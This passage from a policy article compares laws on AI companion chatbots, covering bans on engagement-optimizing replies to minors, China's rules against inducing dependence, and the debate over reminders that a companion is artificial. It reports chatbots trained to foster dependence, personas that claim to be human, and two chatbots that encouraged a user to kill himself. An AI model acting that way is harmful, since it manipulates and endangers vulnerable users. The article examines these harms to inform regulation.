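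Article 48 comes closer by banning replies to minors that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. But because the ban applies to replies, a regulator would have to show that a particular message put engagement before safety. The ban would also do less to restrict a company whose chatbot has few guardrails to override. The attorney general can act against the model itself by seeking the destruction of its algorithms, but only if they were trained on unlawfully obtained data, whatever the training goal.

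China's rules go furthest. They forbid services whose goals include replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. A reward model that favors dependence would seem to violate this, but a company could say that it was aiming for enjoyable conversations and that long ones were only a sign of success. Regulators may be able to challenge that claim, because companies must file safety assessments covering training data and how long people use the service.

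None of the four laws bans engagement as a training signal outright. A complete ban would probably be too broad, since in experiments at Meta and Slingshot AI the effects depended on which signal was used. A narrower rule could require companies to test any engagement reward on conversations with distressed users before release, and to publish how it changed the replies. Answers to the FTC's questions about engagement could help lawmakers write such a rule by revealing which signals companies use.

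### Arguments over disclosure

Reminders that a companion is artificial cost little to provide, leave adults free to choose, and are easy for regulators to check. They also correct the deception when personas claim to be human. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues that people may know they are talking to a machine and still begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

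Michal Luria objects that users already know the companion isn't real and react the same way anyway, which fits both the farewell experiments and Chail's attachment to Sarai. A notice repeated every few hours is also easy to ignore, and it could even make someone who feels that nobody else cares lonelier.

Luria's point is a strong objection to disclosure as a way to inform users, but Bores mainly defends it as a way to interrupt them. The farewell experiments didn't test this use, because nobody reminded participants while they were deciding whether to stay. A platform could test it by randomly varying the timing and wording of reminders, then measuring users' attachment and distress over several months, as well as their time on the app.

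Even if reminders weaken attachment, they don't change the persona's replies. Nowatzki knew that Erin and Crystal were chatbots, and both still encouraged him to kill himself.
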